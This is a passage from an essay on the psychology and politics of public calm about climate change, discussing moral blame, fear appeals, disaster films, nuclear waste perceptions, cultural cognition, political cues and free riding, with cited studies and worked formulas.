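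In Gilbert's account, a missing villain would leave people indifferent. The argument about guilt adds that being partly to blame gives them a motive to deny the problem. Markowitz and Shariff mostly applied research on other subjects to climate change, so their list shows what could weaken moral judgement but not how much effect each item has. Research by Zoe Leviston and Iain Walker, among others, suggests that moral attitudes and a sense of responsibility predict environmental behaviour better than expected personal harm or emotional reactions to climate change do. If so, moral judgement may matter a great deal among people who see climate change as a wrong, although people who already behave in environmentally friendly ways may also come to see doing so as a duty.

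People can also be morally outraged when nobody intended any harm. Rottman and Young (2019) cite earlier research that found intent matters much less when people judge disgusting or taboo acts than when they judge harmful ones. Gilbert's jokes about kittens and gay sex depend on taboos of this kind. Pollution could become offensive in the same way, as something dirty, even if people never saw the polluters as enemies.

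### Terrorism and climate change in American policy

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, examined the same contrast as Gilbert but attributed less of it to intention. The United States had responded aggressively to terrorism and done very little about climate change. For the United States alone, the Iraq War had cost more than the expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions.

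Sunstein's explanation was that Americans made a rough comparison of costs and benefits. They believed that strong action against terrorism would bring them large benefits soon at an acceptable cost. They did not expect strong action on climate change to help Americans much in the near future, and were unwilling to pay a great deal for it. Sunstein thought several psychological tendencies influenced these beliefs:

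- the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind;
- probability neglect, in which a frightening outcome leads people to ignore how unlikely it is;
- outrage;
- short-sightedness about the future.

Only outrage requires somebody to be angry with. The others would apply equally to a sudden, vivid natural disaster. Media coverage could also produce much of the difference, because a spectacular attack stays in the news for weeks and is easy to recall. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein suggested that terrorists understand this and choose attacks that cause fear out of proportion to the likely harm.

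Polls also suggest that public alarm can fade even when a threat is deliberate. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites surveys by Herron and Jenkins-Smith in which almost 50 percent of Americans strongly agreed in 2001 that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 the figure was 30 percent, although terrorists were no less malicious. By March 2026, terrorism ranked as low as climate change when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

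The cost of the Iraq War is a poor measure of how much the public feared terrorism, since governments start wars for several reasons and voters do not approve the total cost in advance. Sunstein more usefully predicts that Americans would support significant action on climate change only under one of two conditions, neither of which requires an enemy: they think the cost is acceptably low, or new information, perhaps a dramatic incident, convinces them that they would benefit fairly soon.

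### When it makes sense to react to intention

A deliberate attack can justify a stronger response than a storm that does the same damage, although Gilbert, like Ames and Fiske, treats the stronger reaction to deliberate harm as a distortion. An attacker who succeeds may try again, and may learn from the first attempt. Punishment can also deter attackers.

Suppose that each attack leads to another with probability *q*. The expected number of attacks, including the first, is:

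expected attacks = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.5, the expected number of attacks is 2. If a firm response lowers *q* to 0.2, the number falls to 1.25, so responding prevents an average of 0.75 further attacks. Because retaliation cannot prevent storms, someone who cared only about lives would have a reason to spend more after the attack than after an equally deadly storm, as long as the response worked.

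Past deaths are also a worse guide to future deaths when an enemy is involved. Gilbert compares anthrax with influenza by annual death tolls, but anthrax's past toll is weak evidence of how many people a determined group could kill with it. The toll may be low partly because governments work to prevent attacks. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms (2015)* links the urge to blame to predicting and controlling what other people do, which suggests that the urge may be useful.

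This defence can justify spending more to prevent the next attack, but it cannot justify counting $2,862 of crop losses and other costs as $5,100. Precautions can even be less worthwhile against an enemy than against a flood, because an enemy can switch targets. Guarding airports, for example, may lead attackers to choose trains.

The argument for responding strongly to an enemy depends on whether those responsible for the harm will change their behaviour, and they need not be malicious to do so. A power company does not want to harm anyone, but it will burn less coal if coal becomes expensive enough. Its emissions also continue year after year unless something stops them. The same reasoning therefore supports action against polluters, even though they arouse less anger.

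### A pandemic, a polluter and a machine

The coronavirus pandemic is evidence against the idea that alarm requires an enemy. Some people suspected a deliberate release, but many more were alarmed. The mad cow crisis had already shown that a disease with no attacker could make French consumers abandon beef. The pandemic had two of Gilbert's four features, because it was immediate and, at first, sudden, but most people had no enemy to blame and no broken taboo to be outraged by. It also weakens his example of influenza. Both diseases are respiratory infections that nobody intends, so the lack of an enemy cannot explain why people usually worry less about influenza. Influenza returns every winter, and people are used to it.

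Someone is responsible for negligent pollution but did not intend the harm, which is often slow and statistical. Experiments suggest that people judge a polluter partly by how directly it caused the harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans, and confirmed that people judge an action less harshly when it causes harm as a by-product than when it causes harm directly. In three experiments on a lawsuit over toxic exposure, Sevier (2023) found that jurors were less likely to hold a company liable for what someone else had done on its behalf, and awarded lower punitive damages against it than against the person who had directly harmed the victim.

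Harming more people does not necessarily lead to more punishment. The TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties* describes a study by Loran Nordgren and Mary McDonnell of 136 American cases from 2000 to 2009. In each case, a jury had found people from corporations guilty of negligently exposing the public to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Those who had harmed more people were ordered to pay lower punitive damages. Large cases may differ from small ones in other ways, such as the quality of the defence lawyers, but Nordgren and McDonnell found the same pattern in the laboratory. The harm from greenhouse gas emissions is a by-product, reaches its victims indirectly and affects enormous numbers of people, all of which seem to reduce blame.

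A machine could act with intention but without ill will. For example, an automated system built to maximise a factory's output might drain a river for its water supply and, when farmers block one channel, open another. It would adapt and repeat the harm as an enemy would, but without malice towards the farmers. Anyone who fears enemies because they adapt and persist should fear this system too, while someone who reacts mainly to malice might see only an industrial accident. Punishment would deter the machine only if its goal gave it a reason to avoid punishment, but punishment could still influence the company that installed it.

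The existing experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on how the machine causes harm. If it harms the farmers as a means to its goal, it resembles the executive who cut workers' pay to make them work harder. People saw that loss as larger even without any hatred on the executive's part. If the harm is only a side effect, people may judge it more leniently, unless they regard a foreseen side effect as intentional, as they did with Knobe's chairman. Both predictions assume that people see the machine as an agent. Researchers could test this by adding a third version to the river experiment, in which an automated pump diverts the water, and checking whether people still add up the costs correctly.

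## What happens when the missing cues are supplied

If people stay calm about climate change because it lacks vivid images and nearby victims, then experimental messages that supply these cues should make them more worried and more likely to act. But that result wouldn't prove that the missing cues caused the calm, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. If the messages have no effect, the explanation could still be right, since a few minutes of reading may be too little to change how someone has felt for years.

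### Eleven messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 messages proposed by researchers on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one message or, in the control group, read a literary passage. One message made climate change seem closer in place, time and social relation. Another aroused negative emotions with "doom and gloom" descriptions of the consequences.

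The researchers then measured belief in climate change and its dangers, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

| Outcome | Message that reduced distance | Message that aroused negative emotion |
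|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | Rose by 2.3 points, the largest effect of any message | Smaller effect than reducing distance |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | Rose among people who already believed at least moderately | Fell among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | Rose, but by less than with negative emotion | Rose by 12.1 percent, the largest effect of any message |
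| Trees planted | Appeared to fall | Appeared to fall |

The effects were largest for the response that took the least effort. People needed only a click to say they would share a fact, and the gloomy message increased this stated willingness more than any message increased belief or policy support. None of the 11 messages led people to plant more trees than the control group did.

Tree planting may have fallen because people ran short of time. The messages that seemed to reduce it also took the longest to get through, and people who had set aside 15 minutes for a survey had less time left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for this, some messages still reduced tree planting, but five others increased it, including one about the scientific consensus. The adjustment was exploratory, and people who spend longer on a message may differ in other ways. About half of the control group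 also completed all eight pages of the task, which left limited room for any message to increase tree planting.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that making the danger more vivid made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, a cue could increase worry and reduce action at the same time. None of the experiment's four main outcomes measured worry, so it cannot show whether the gloomy message failed to frighten people or frightened them without making them more willing to work.

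Making climate change seem closer strengthened belief in it even among sceptics, but did little to increase their support for climate policies. This is harder to explain by a lack of time, because answering questions about policy takes little effort. People can evidently become more convinced of a danger without becoming keener on the proposed remedy.

### A disaster film

The film *The Day After Tomorrow* supplied much stronger cues than a survey message can. In it, global warming shuts down an ocean current, a giant wave sweeps through Manhattan, and an ice age suddenly begins. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans a week before the film's release in May 2004 and again about a month later.

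In Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, named after the film, 83 percent of the film's viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of people who had not seen it. Viewers were also more worried and more supportive of climate policy after Leiserowitz accounted for their politics and demographics. However, people chose whether to see the film, and those who did may have differed from those who did not in ways the surveys did not measure.

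About a tenth of Americans saw the film in cinemas. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised concern across the country by only about 1.1 points (0.1 × 11). Interest was also brief, with traffic to websites about global warming higher than usual only from 10 days before the release until 19 days after.

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) distinguishes concern from worry. Both viewers and non-viewers of the film expressed high concern about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. Leiserowitz thought this difference helped explain why Americans said they were concerned about global warming but ranked it low among national problems, a pattern Gallup still found in 2026.

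In a British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned 301 people at a Norwich cinema just before and just after they watched the film, which avoided comparing viewers with people who had stayed at home. Only 5 percent said they had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26 percent of viewers became more concerned, 12 percent became less concerned, and the rest gave the same answer both times.

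Concern about biodiversity loss and radioactive waste also rose, while concern about poverty, AIDS and terrorism did not change significantly. This is further evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, although two hours may be too short a time to exhaust one.

But the film made viewers think they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetime. Their average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Many could not tell where the science ended, and some concluded that the whole thing was fantasy. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz report that German viewers also rated climate change as less probable after the film but were more willing to act on it. This fits the idea that feelings can move people regardless of how likely they think a hazard is. The results also show that an audience may stop believing the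 message when a vivid image is too extreme.

Right after the film, 44 percent of the Norwich viewers said they already did something about climate change and would try to do more. Another 15 percent wanted to act but did not know enough about what to do. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the viewers. Some said they now recycled more, but many said that everyday matters had soon replaced their concern. Because the group was so small and no one checked what its members did at home, the discussions are weak evidence for or against a lasting change.

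### Living through floods, fires and heat

A real flood is more credible than the film. Weber expected people to learn extremely effectively from personal experience of the damage, but research so far suggests they learn rather poorly from it. *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019), Peter Howe and colleagues' review of 73 papers, found mixed evidence that weather affects opinion, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events. The papers measured both weather and opinion in so many ways that their results are hard to combine.

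Where there is an effect, it may not last. In *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (2016), David Konisky and colleagues compared Americans' survey answers with records of extreme weather where they lived. People were modestly more concerned about climate change if their area had recently had extreme weather, but events over longer periods made no difference. Yet concern in Australia was still much higher in 2022 than before the bushfires of 2019–20. Those fires burned for months and dominated the national news, so they may have affected people far from the flames in a way that a local storm does not. National polls cannot show how much of the rise the fires caused.

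Voting is a better measure of action than stated concern, especially when the proposal would cost voters money. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger, 2020) examines votes on costly climate-related ballot measures in California. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 km of a recent wildfire, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 km. The effect was concentrated in Democratic-voting areas and was close to zero in heavily Republican ones.

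This supports part of Weber's account. A frightening event nearby did change how people voted, at some cost to themselves. But the same smoke had almost no effect on votes in Republican areas. Weber had said that a disaster would raise concern about global warming only if people thought warming had caused it, and in the United States that belief depends heavily on party. The figures are for neighbourhoods, so they cannot show which residents changed their minds, but they suggest that supplying the cue is not enough when people disagree about what it signals.

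### Fear appeals and efficacy

Health campaigners have tried to frighten people for much longer than climate campaigners have. A fear appeal is a message that emphasises the harm people will suffer if they do not follow its advice. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

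On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages raised fear much more, by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples that measured it. Messages can therefore frighten people fairly easily, but they have a smaller effect on persuasion.

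In 21 samples with at least three levels of threat, the most frightening messages did not reliably outperform the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. Efficacy covers the belief that one can take the recommended step (self-efficacy) and the belief that the step will work (response efficacy). For example, a leaflet might tell smokers that they can quit and that quitting will lower their risk of cancer.

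Researchers disagree about what happens without such a statement. The two main views are easy to compare in a simple formula:

effect of a fear appeal = *a* + *bE*

*E* is 1 if the message includes an efficacy statement and 0 if it does not. On the strong view, *a* is negative, because frightened people who see no way to protect themselves become defensive and the message backfires. The weak view requires only that *b* is positive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for the weak view but not the strong one, and they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

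This seems to conflict with the 63-country experiment, where the gloomy message reduced support for policies among doubters. An average over many health messages could miss such a reaction in a politically divided audience. Researchers also still disagree about health messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

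Efficacy is a particular problem for climate change, because cutting one's own emissions gives almost no personal protection. Campaigners can honestly say that people are able to fly less, but not that flying less will protect them from heatwaves. Response efficacy depends on collective action, such as a law that makes everyone cut emissions, and people may doubt that such action will happen. Fear is therefore likely to change climate behaviour less than it changes health behaviour.

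Evidence about behaviour is also thinner than the number of studies suggests. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

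Fear may also work differently from how Weber described it. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in which emotion mainly helps people learn from what they have just done. A driver who gets a fright while overtaking on a bend, for example, resolves never to do it again. If this is right, people learn best from fear when it closely follows a mistake. Emitting carbon dioxide never produces that kind of fright, so a film or leaflet would have to frighten people without the lesson that usually comes with fear.

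### The single action bias

Even when worry leads people to act, they may not do enough. Weber explained the single action bias, the tendency to stop after one precaution, by comparing fear to a warning flag that comes down once people have done something, even if it wasn't the most effective step.

The idea came from Weber's research in the early 1990s on farmers in the American Midwest. Those who were concerned about global warming tended to respond in one of three ways. Some changed how they farmed, for example by irrigating. Some protected their income by fixing crop prices in advance on the futures market. Others lobbied the government for help. Hardly any did more than one of these, even though a combination might have protected them better.

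A farmer could behave this way without any bias. Suppose drought costs a farm an average of $1,000 a year, and irrigation and insurance would each remove 40 percent of the remaining loss. Whichever the farmer buys first saves $400 a year, but the second saves only $240 (40 percent of the remaining $600). If each costs $300 a year, a farmer who calculates perfectly will buy one and stop. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that farmers stop even when a second step would save more than it costs.

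The later finding that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops is also limited because it is based on whether they had storage, not when or why they acquired it. Some farmers may have inherited a barn, for example, rather than built one because they were worried about the climate. Neither study measured whether farmers' worry fell after they took the first step, which is the central claim.

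Weber also cites radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after they find one abnormality and so miss others. The behaviour looks similar, but finding a tumour seems unlikely to relieve a radiologist's worry. The radiologist may stop because they think the search has succeeded.

Fear appeals work better when they recommend something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommend a lasting habit, such as exercise. One possible explanation is that people's alarm subsides after they take a single step. Another, which Tannenbaum and colleagues tested, is that doing something once takes less effort.

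In the 63-country experiment, however, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, as did people who were willing to share climate information. The bias could still exist, because committed people may do more of everything even if each step makes them a little less inclined to take the next. The farm correlations have the same flaw, because they also compare different people.

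Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, came closer to a causal test with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video that presented cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched a version that presented them as a way to limit climate change, and a control group saw no video. The adaptation video strengthened support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the other video had no significant effect. If thinking about protection relieved worry, the adaptation video should have weakened that support.

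Byfuglien and colleagues also checked which farmers applied for a cover crop subsidy later that year. Neither video affected applications, so again a message changed what people said without changing their behavior. However, the study tested the effect of watching a video about a precaution, not of taking one, and only 369 farmers answered all the questions about policy. A more direct test would give free crop insurance to a random half of a group of farmers, then check whether their worry fell by more than their risk did and whether they dropped other precautions still worth taking.

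## Slow hazards that did cause alarm, and political explanations of calm

Some slow, statistical hazards have frightened people for decades outside experiments. The harm from a small leak of buried nuclear waste would probably appear only as a slightly higher rate of cancer many years later. Low doses of radiation and traces of pesticide in food pose similar dangers. People have been alarmed by all of these, so delay and abstraction are not enough to keep them calm.

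### Nuclear waste

In 1987, Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate site for the first permanent American store of highly radioactive waste. Most technical experts thought deep burial was safe, but 69 percent of Nevadans said in 1989 that they would vote against the site, and 80 percent said so in 1991, according to Slovic, Flynn and Layman in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*. This was alarm and not just stated concern, since the legislature outlawed storing such waste in the state and the governor told state agencies to disregard federal applications for permits.

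Between 1988 and 1990, the researchers asked 3,334 people in four surveys for the first thoughts or images that came to mind when they heard of an underground nuclear waste repository. The question came before any that asked for opinions. People gave exactly 10,000 answers, including these:

| Kind of answer | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous or toxic | 1,683 |
| Death or sickness | 783 |
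| Environmental damage | 692 |
| Bad or negative | 681 |
| Scary | 401 |
| War, weapons and the military | 232 |
| Safe | 37 |
| Criticism of the decision makers or the process | 32 |

Almost nobody mentioned electricity or any of its benefits. German researchers got a similar result in 2022, when they asked 2,490 people about the advantages of a planned repository. Most named none or said there weren't any, according to *Positive aspects of high-level waste disposal*.

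In Nevada, more than 90 percent of those who rated their first image as very negative said they would vote against the repository. More than half of those whose first image was positive said they would vote for it. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, but people who opposed the site for other reasons might also have rated their images as negative.

Slovic and colleagues traced much of the fear to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, people's descriptions of a typical reactor accident resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. In the national survey, 72 percent expected road or rail accidents while waste was being taken to the repository, and similar numbers expected trouble from earthquakes or volcanoes. Experts may regard buried waste as a slow hazard, but many of the people who feared it were picturing a sudden disaster, so nuclear waste is a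 less clear counterexample than it seems.

Slowness may also make radiation more frightening. Kai Erikson, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, thought people dread radiation accidents partly because the contamination stays in the ground and in survivors' bodies, so that "an 'all clear' is never sounded".

### Radiation, pesticides and dirty air

Sources of radiation make the best comparison because the physical agent is much the same. Slovic reports in *The perception gap* (2012) that Americans see nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, but see medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as much lower ones. Most radiation experts think the public overrates the risks of nuclear power and waste and underrates those of X-rays and radon. All four can cause cancer years after exposure, so delay cannot explain the difference.

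Pesticide residues worry Europeans more than food poisoning does. *Food Safety in the EU* (2025) reports interviews with 26,374 people for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Asked to choose their main concerns from a list, 39 percent picked residues and 32 percent picked contamination by bacteria, viruses and parasites. Yet according to EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food*, residues in the foods that inspectors tested in 2024 posed a low risk to health. The seven-point gap is modest, and choosing an item from a list is much weaker evidence of alarm than outlawing a repository, but people did not overlook the slow hazard.

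Outdoor air pollution kills far more people than any of these. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 4.9 million deaths in 2023 to fine particles in outdoor air. Adding ozone and smoke from household fuel brings the total to 7.9 million, about one death in eight worldwide. Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) reports a newer estimate that meeting those targets could save 9 million lives a year. Estimates can differ so widely because nobody can identify which individual deaths the pollution caused.

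Americans, however, hardly ever name pollution as the country's most important problem. That is only weak evidence that people everywhere are calm about dirty air, because 90 percent of deaths from air pollution are in low- and middle-income countries, including more than two million each in India and China.

Several features might separate the frightening hazards from the others:

| Hazard | Made by people | Lingers in the body or surroundings | Clear benefit to those exposed | Public response |
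|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste | Yes | Yes | No | Alarm |
| Pesticide residues | Yes | Yes | No | Concern |
| Medical X-rays | Yes | No | Yes | Little concern |
| Radon | No | Yes | No | Little concern |
| Outdoor air pollution | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Low salience, at least in the US |

Contamination alone does not distinguish the frightening hazards from the others, since radon and soot also get into people's lungs. Having someone to blame does not distinguish them either, because people can blame car makers and power companies for polluted air. The frightening hazards are both artificial and of no obvious use to the people exposed, whereas polluted air often comes from people's own cars and stoves. But with only five hazards and many features to choose from, some combination was bound to fit. The dread that people reported when rating other hazards is not an independent explanation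 unless researchers can say what causes it.

Distrust contributed to the alarm in Nevada. Nationally, 68 percent of people doubted that the Department of Energy, which ran the repository programme, would promptly disclose accidents. The department's weapons plants had leaked so much waste that the clean-up was expected to cost more than $150 billion. Slovic and colleagues compare this loss of trust to an employer's after a bookkeeper embezzles once. A hundred honest actions afterwards would do little to restore it.

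But distrust does not seem necessary for worry. In the European survey, 70 percent of people trusted national authorities for information about food risks, and 82 percent trusted farmers, who spray the pesticides. Even in the American surveys, only 32 of the 10,000 associations criticised the decision makers or the process. Perhaps distrust mainly stops official reassurance from reducing fear.

News and conversation also affect which hazards frighten people. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, describes how people and groups can strengthen or weaken a sense of risk as they pass on information. Reporters can cover a leak at a nuclear plant on the other side of the world, but they can't cover an individual death from fine particles, because nobody can identify one. This framework can describe either alarm or calm afterwards, but to explain why one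 hazard causes alarm and another does not, researchers would have to predict which messages will spread.

These cases are evidence against the simple claim that people stay calm about slow, statistical hazards. They are weaker evidence against Weber's broader view that alarm depends on affective cues, because nuclear waste has many such cues. They don't show whether people are calm about climate change because its cues are weak or for some reason other than a lack of fear.

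### Scientific knowledge and group loyalty

One alternative explanation is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit the values of one's own group. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) compared it with the view that people worry too little because they don't understand the science or are poor at technical reasoning. If that view were right, people who know more science and are better with numbers should be more worried.

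The researchers asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They tested scientific knowledge with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and numeracy with word problems. Other questions measured values, to distinguish "hierarchical individualists", who favour clear lines of authority and dislike collective interference in people's choices, from "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective provision and tend to be suspicious of industry.

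| Group | Average risk rating | Correlation of the rating with scientific knowledge and numeracy combined |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 7.4 | 0.08 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 3.15 | −0.12 |

Across the whole sample, people with more scientific knowledge and better numeracy were slightly less worried (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09). The two groups were furthest apart among the most knowledgeable people, and the same was true of their views on nuclear power. But knowledge and numeracy accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation within either group, so the widening is much smaller than the four-point gap itself.

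Kahan and colleagues argue that this pattern makes sense from each person's point of view. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who talks anxiously about climate change may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's belief will affect the climate, so getting the science wrong does them almost no harm, while disagreeing with their friends could harm them a lot. People who reason well are better at finding evidence for what their group already thinks. The survey did not observe anyone reasoning or losing friends, and the researchers say that experiments should test this interpretation.

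A vivid, nearby disaster that moved one group and not the other would favour cultural cognition over missing cues. The Californian wildfires come close, because they moved voters mainly in Democratic areas. The evidence would be stronger still if people became worried when someone who shared their values delivered a warning, but not when an outsider delivered it in the same words.

Psychologists who emphasise feeling have a good reply to part of this. Weber's argument was about worry, not knowledge, and someone can pass a science test without feeling anything about the climate. The paper accepts that weak feelings about remote dangers may still matter, and Slovic and Peters, who co-wrote it, had helped to develop the affect heuristic. Values could also influence people through their feelings, if those who distrust industry react badly to the thought of its emissions before they consider any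 evidence.

The reply does not explain why the groups differ so much when the danger is equally delayed for both. But cultural cognition also has trouble explaining reactions to nuclear waste. People gave Slovic's team about equally negative images of it whatever their politics, even though Kahan's team later found a cultural divide over nuclear power. Nuclear waste and nuclear power are different subjects, and political persuasion is not the same as the values Kahan's team measured. Even so, a frightening enough image may lead people to agree when their values would otherwise divide them.

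### Cues from political leaders

Group loyalty can explain why some people worry more than others, but not why a whole country's worry rises and falls within a few years. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. Delay and abstractness don't explain the drop either, since warming was no more delayed or abstract in 2010 than in 2007.

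Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a measure of American concern for every quarter from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, the economy and statements by political leaders. Leaders' statements and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also affected concern, but the coverage itself depended largely on those two factors. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little.

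*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) links changes in public concern to events. Concern rose after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006. It fell after Republicans began questioning how serious climate change was in 2007, recovered briefly while the House of Representatives was pushing climate legislation in 2009, and dropped again when conservatives campaigned against the Senate's version. On this account, people who cannot judge the science themselves take their view from politicians they trust.

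The statistical evidence is less secure than the story. A simple version of the model is:

concern this quarter = *a* + *b* × leaders' statements + *c* × economy + … + *r* × concern last quarter

The researchers left the last term out of their published results. When they included it, none of the other effects was statistically significant. They defend leaving it out on the grounds that it can hide real effects when the causes drift over time. That is a recognised problem, but so is the risk that, without the term, two things that happened to drift together over nine years can look like cause and effect, and 36 quarters is a small sample. Politicians may also choose to attack a policy when they see that voters are losing interest in it.

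The share of people in Britain who were concerned about global warming also fell, from 82 percent in 2005–06 to 60 percent in the early 2010s, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024). Republican politicians are unlikely to have caused the British decline, so the recession probably explains part of the American decline as well.

To separate the effect of leaders' cues from the other explanations, researchers would need a case in which a party changed its position while the economy, the weather and news images stayed much the same. If only the party's supporters then changed their minds, a lack of fear would be a poor explanation for the change.

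Psychologists can point out that *An Inconvenient Truth* supplied vivid images and raised concern strongly, though briefly. But Gore was also a Democratic leader, so the film's effect is consistent with both the psychological and the political explanations. Psychologists can add that a national average is a poor way to detect the effect of a flood in one state. A leader's warning may also work by making people afraid, in which case politics determines who receives the warning, but fear still causes the concern.

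### When one person's alarm changes nothing

Even someone who is frightened and believes the science may do little, because their own effort makes almost no difference. Economists call it free riding when people leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose that an action costs one person *c* and produces a total benefit *B*, which *N* people share equally. Free riding is tempting when:

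*B* ÷ *N* < *c* < *B*

If a homeowner spends $1,000 on insulation that saves no money on bills but prevents $3,000 of climate damage spread across 8 billion people, the world gains a net $2,000. The homeowner's own share of the benefit is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A selfish person would refuse to pay, however vivid the danger seemed.

Paying attention can be a poor bargain for the same reason. Rational inattention means ignoring information that costs more to take in than it is worth. A selfish voter should study climate policy only if:

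*p* × *V* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the voter's decision changes the outcome, *V* is what the better outcome is worth to that voter, and *k* is the cost of the time. If *p* is 1 in 10 million and *V* is $10,000, an evening of reading is worth a tenth of a cent.

The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. Suppose the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 100 million people. A 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $100,000 to the country. A voter who gives strangers' gains only 1 percent of the weight of their own would value that chance at $1,000, which is still a reason to do the reading. Low effort may therefore well be a mistake for the many people who say they care about future generations, though not for someone who is entirely selfish.

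Free riding could explain why people report high concern but make few sacrifices, since answering a survey requires none. The evidence would favour it over the psychological explanations if the same worried people protected themselves promptly but did nothing about shared dangers. The collapse of French beef sales is consistent with this. But people also neglect dangers that mainly harm themselves. Many households go without subsidised flood insurance, and smokers keep smoking although they bear much of the harm. No one can free ride on a neighbour's insurance policy, so something else must explain these cases.

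Free riding also doesn't easily explain opposition to a carbon tax. The tax applies to everyone in the country, so a voter who supports it would not be paying alone. But countries can still free ride on one another, and voters may oppose a national tax for that reason.

Voters may also doubt the remedy. Our World in Data describes an OECD study of 40,000 people in 20 countries in which support for a climate policy depended on whether people thought it would cut emissions, cost them money, or hurt the poor most. Some participants watched a video about the effects of climate change, a video about how policies work, or both. The video about the effects increased support least, which suggests that a lack of fear was not the main obstacle.

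A psychologist could reply that an informational video may not have frightened anybody, and that watching both videos worked best, so the danger still mattered once people understood the remedy. People also vote, give to charity and recycle even when their own contribution is tiny. Pure self-interest cannot explain this behavior, but some of it fits Weber's view that worry moves people to act without calculating how much their contribution matters.

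### Misjudged views of others

Many people will contribute to a shared cause if they think others are doing so. Behavioural scientists call them conditional cooperators, and they may hold back because they underestimate how willing others are to contribute. Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, and discussed the results with Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. Yet in 110 of the countries, most people thought fewer than half of their fellow citizens would. The average guess was 43 percent, and people guessed too low in every country.

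For example, 69 people in a town of 100 might be willing to contribute as long as they expect at least half the town to join them. If they all guess that only 43 will, nobody contributes, even though all 69 may be very worried. Everyone then sees that nobody has contributed, which seems to confirm the guess.

Americans similarly underestimate each other's support for climate policies. In a 2022 study by Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Weber, participants put support for various policies at 37 to 43 percent, when it was actually 66 to 80 percent. Andre and colleagues suspect that the media have given too much space to a small number of sceptics, and that people take slow progress as a sign that others don't care.

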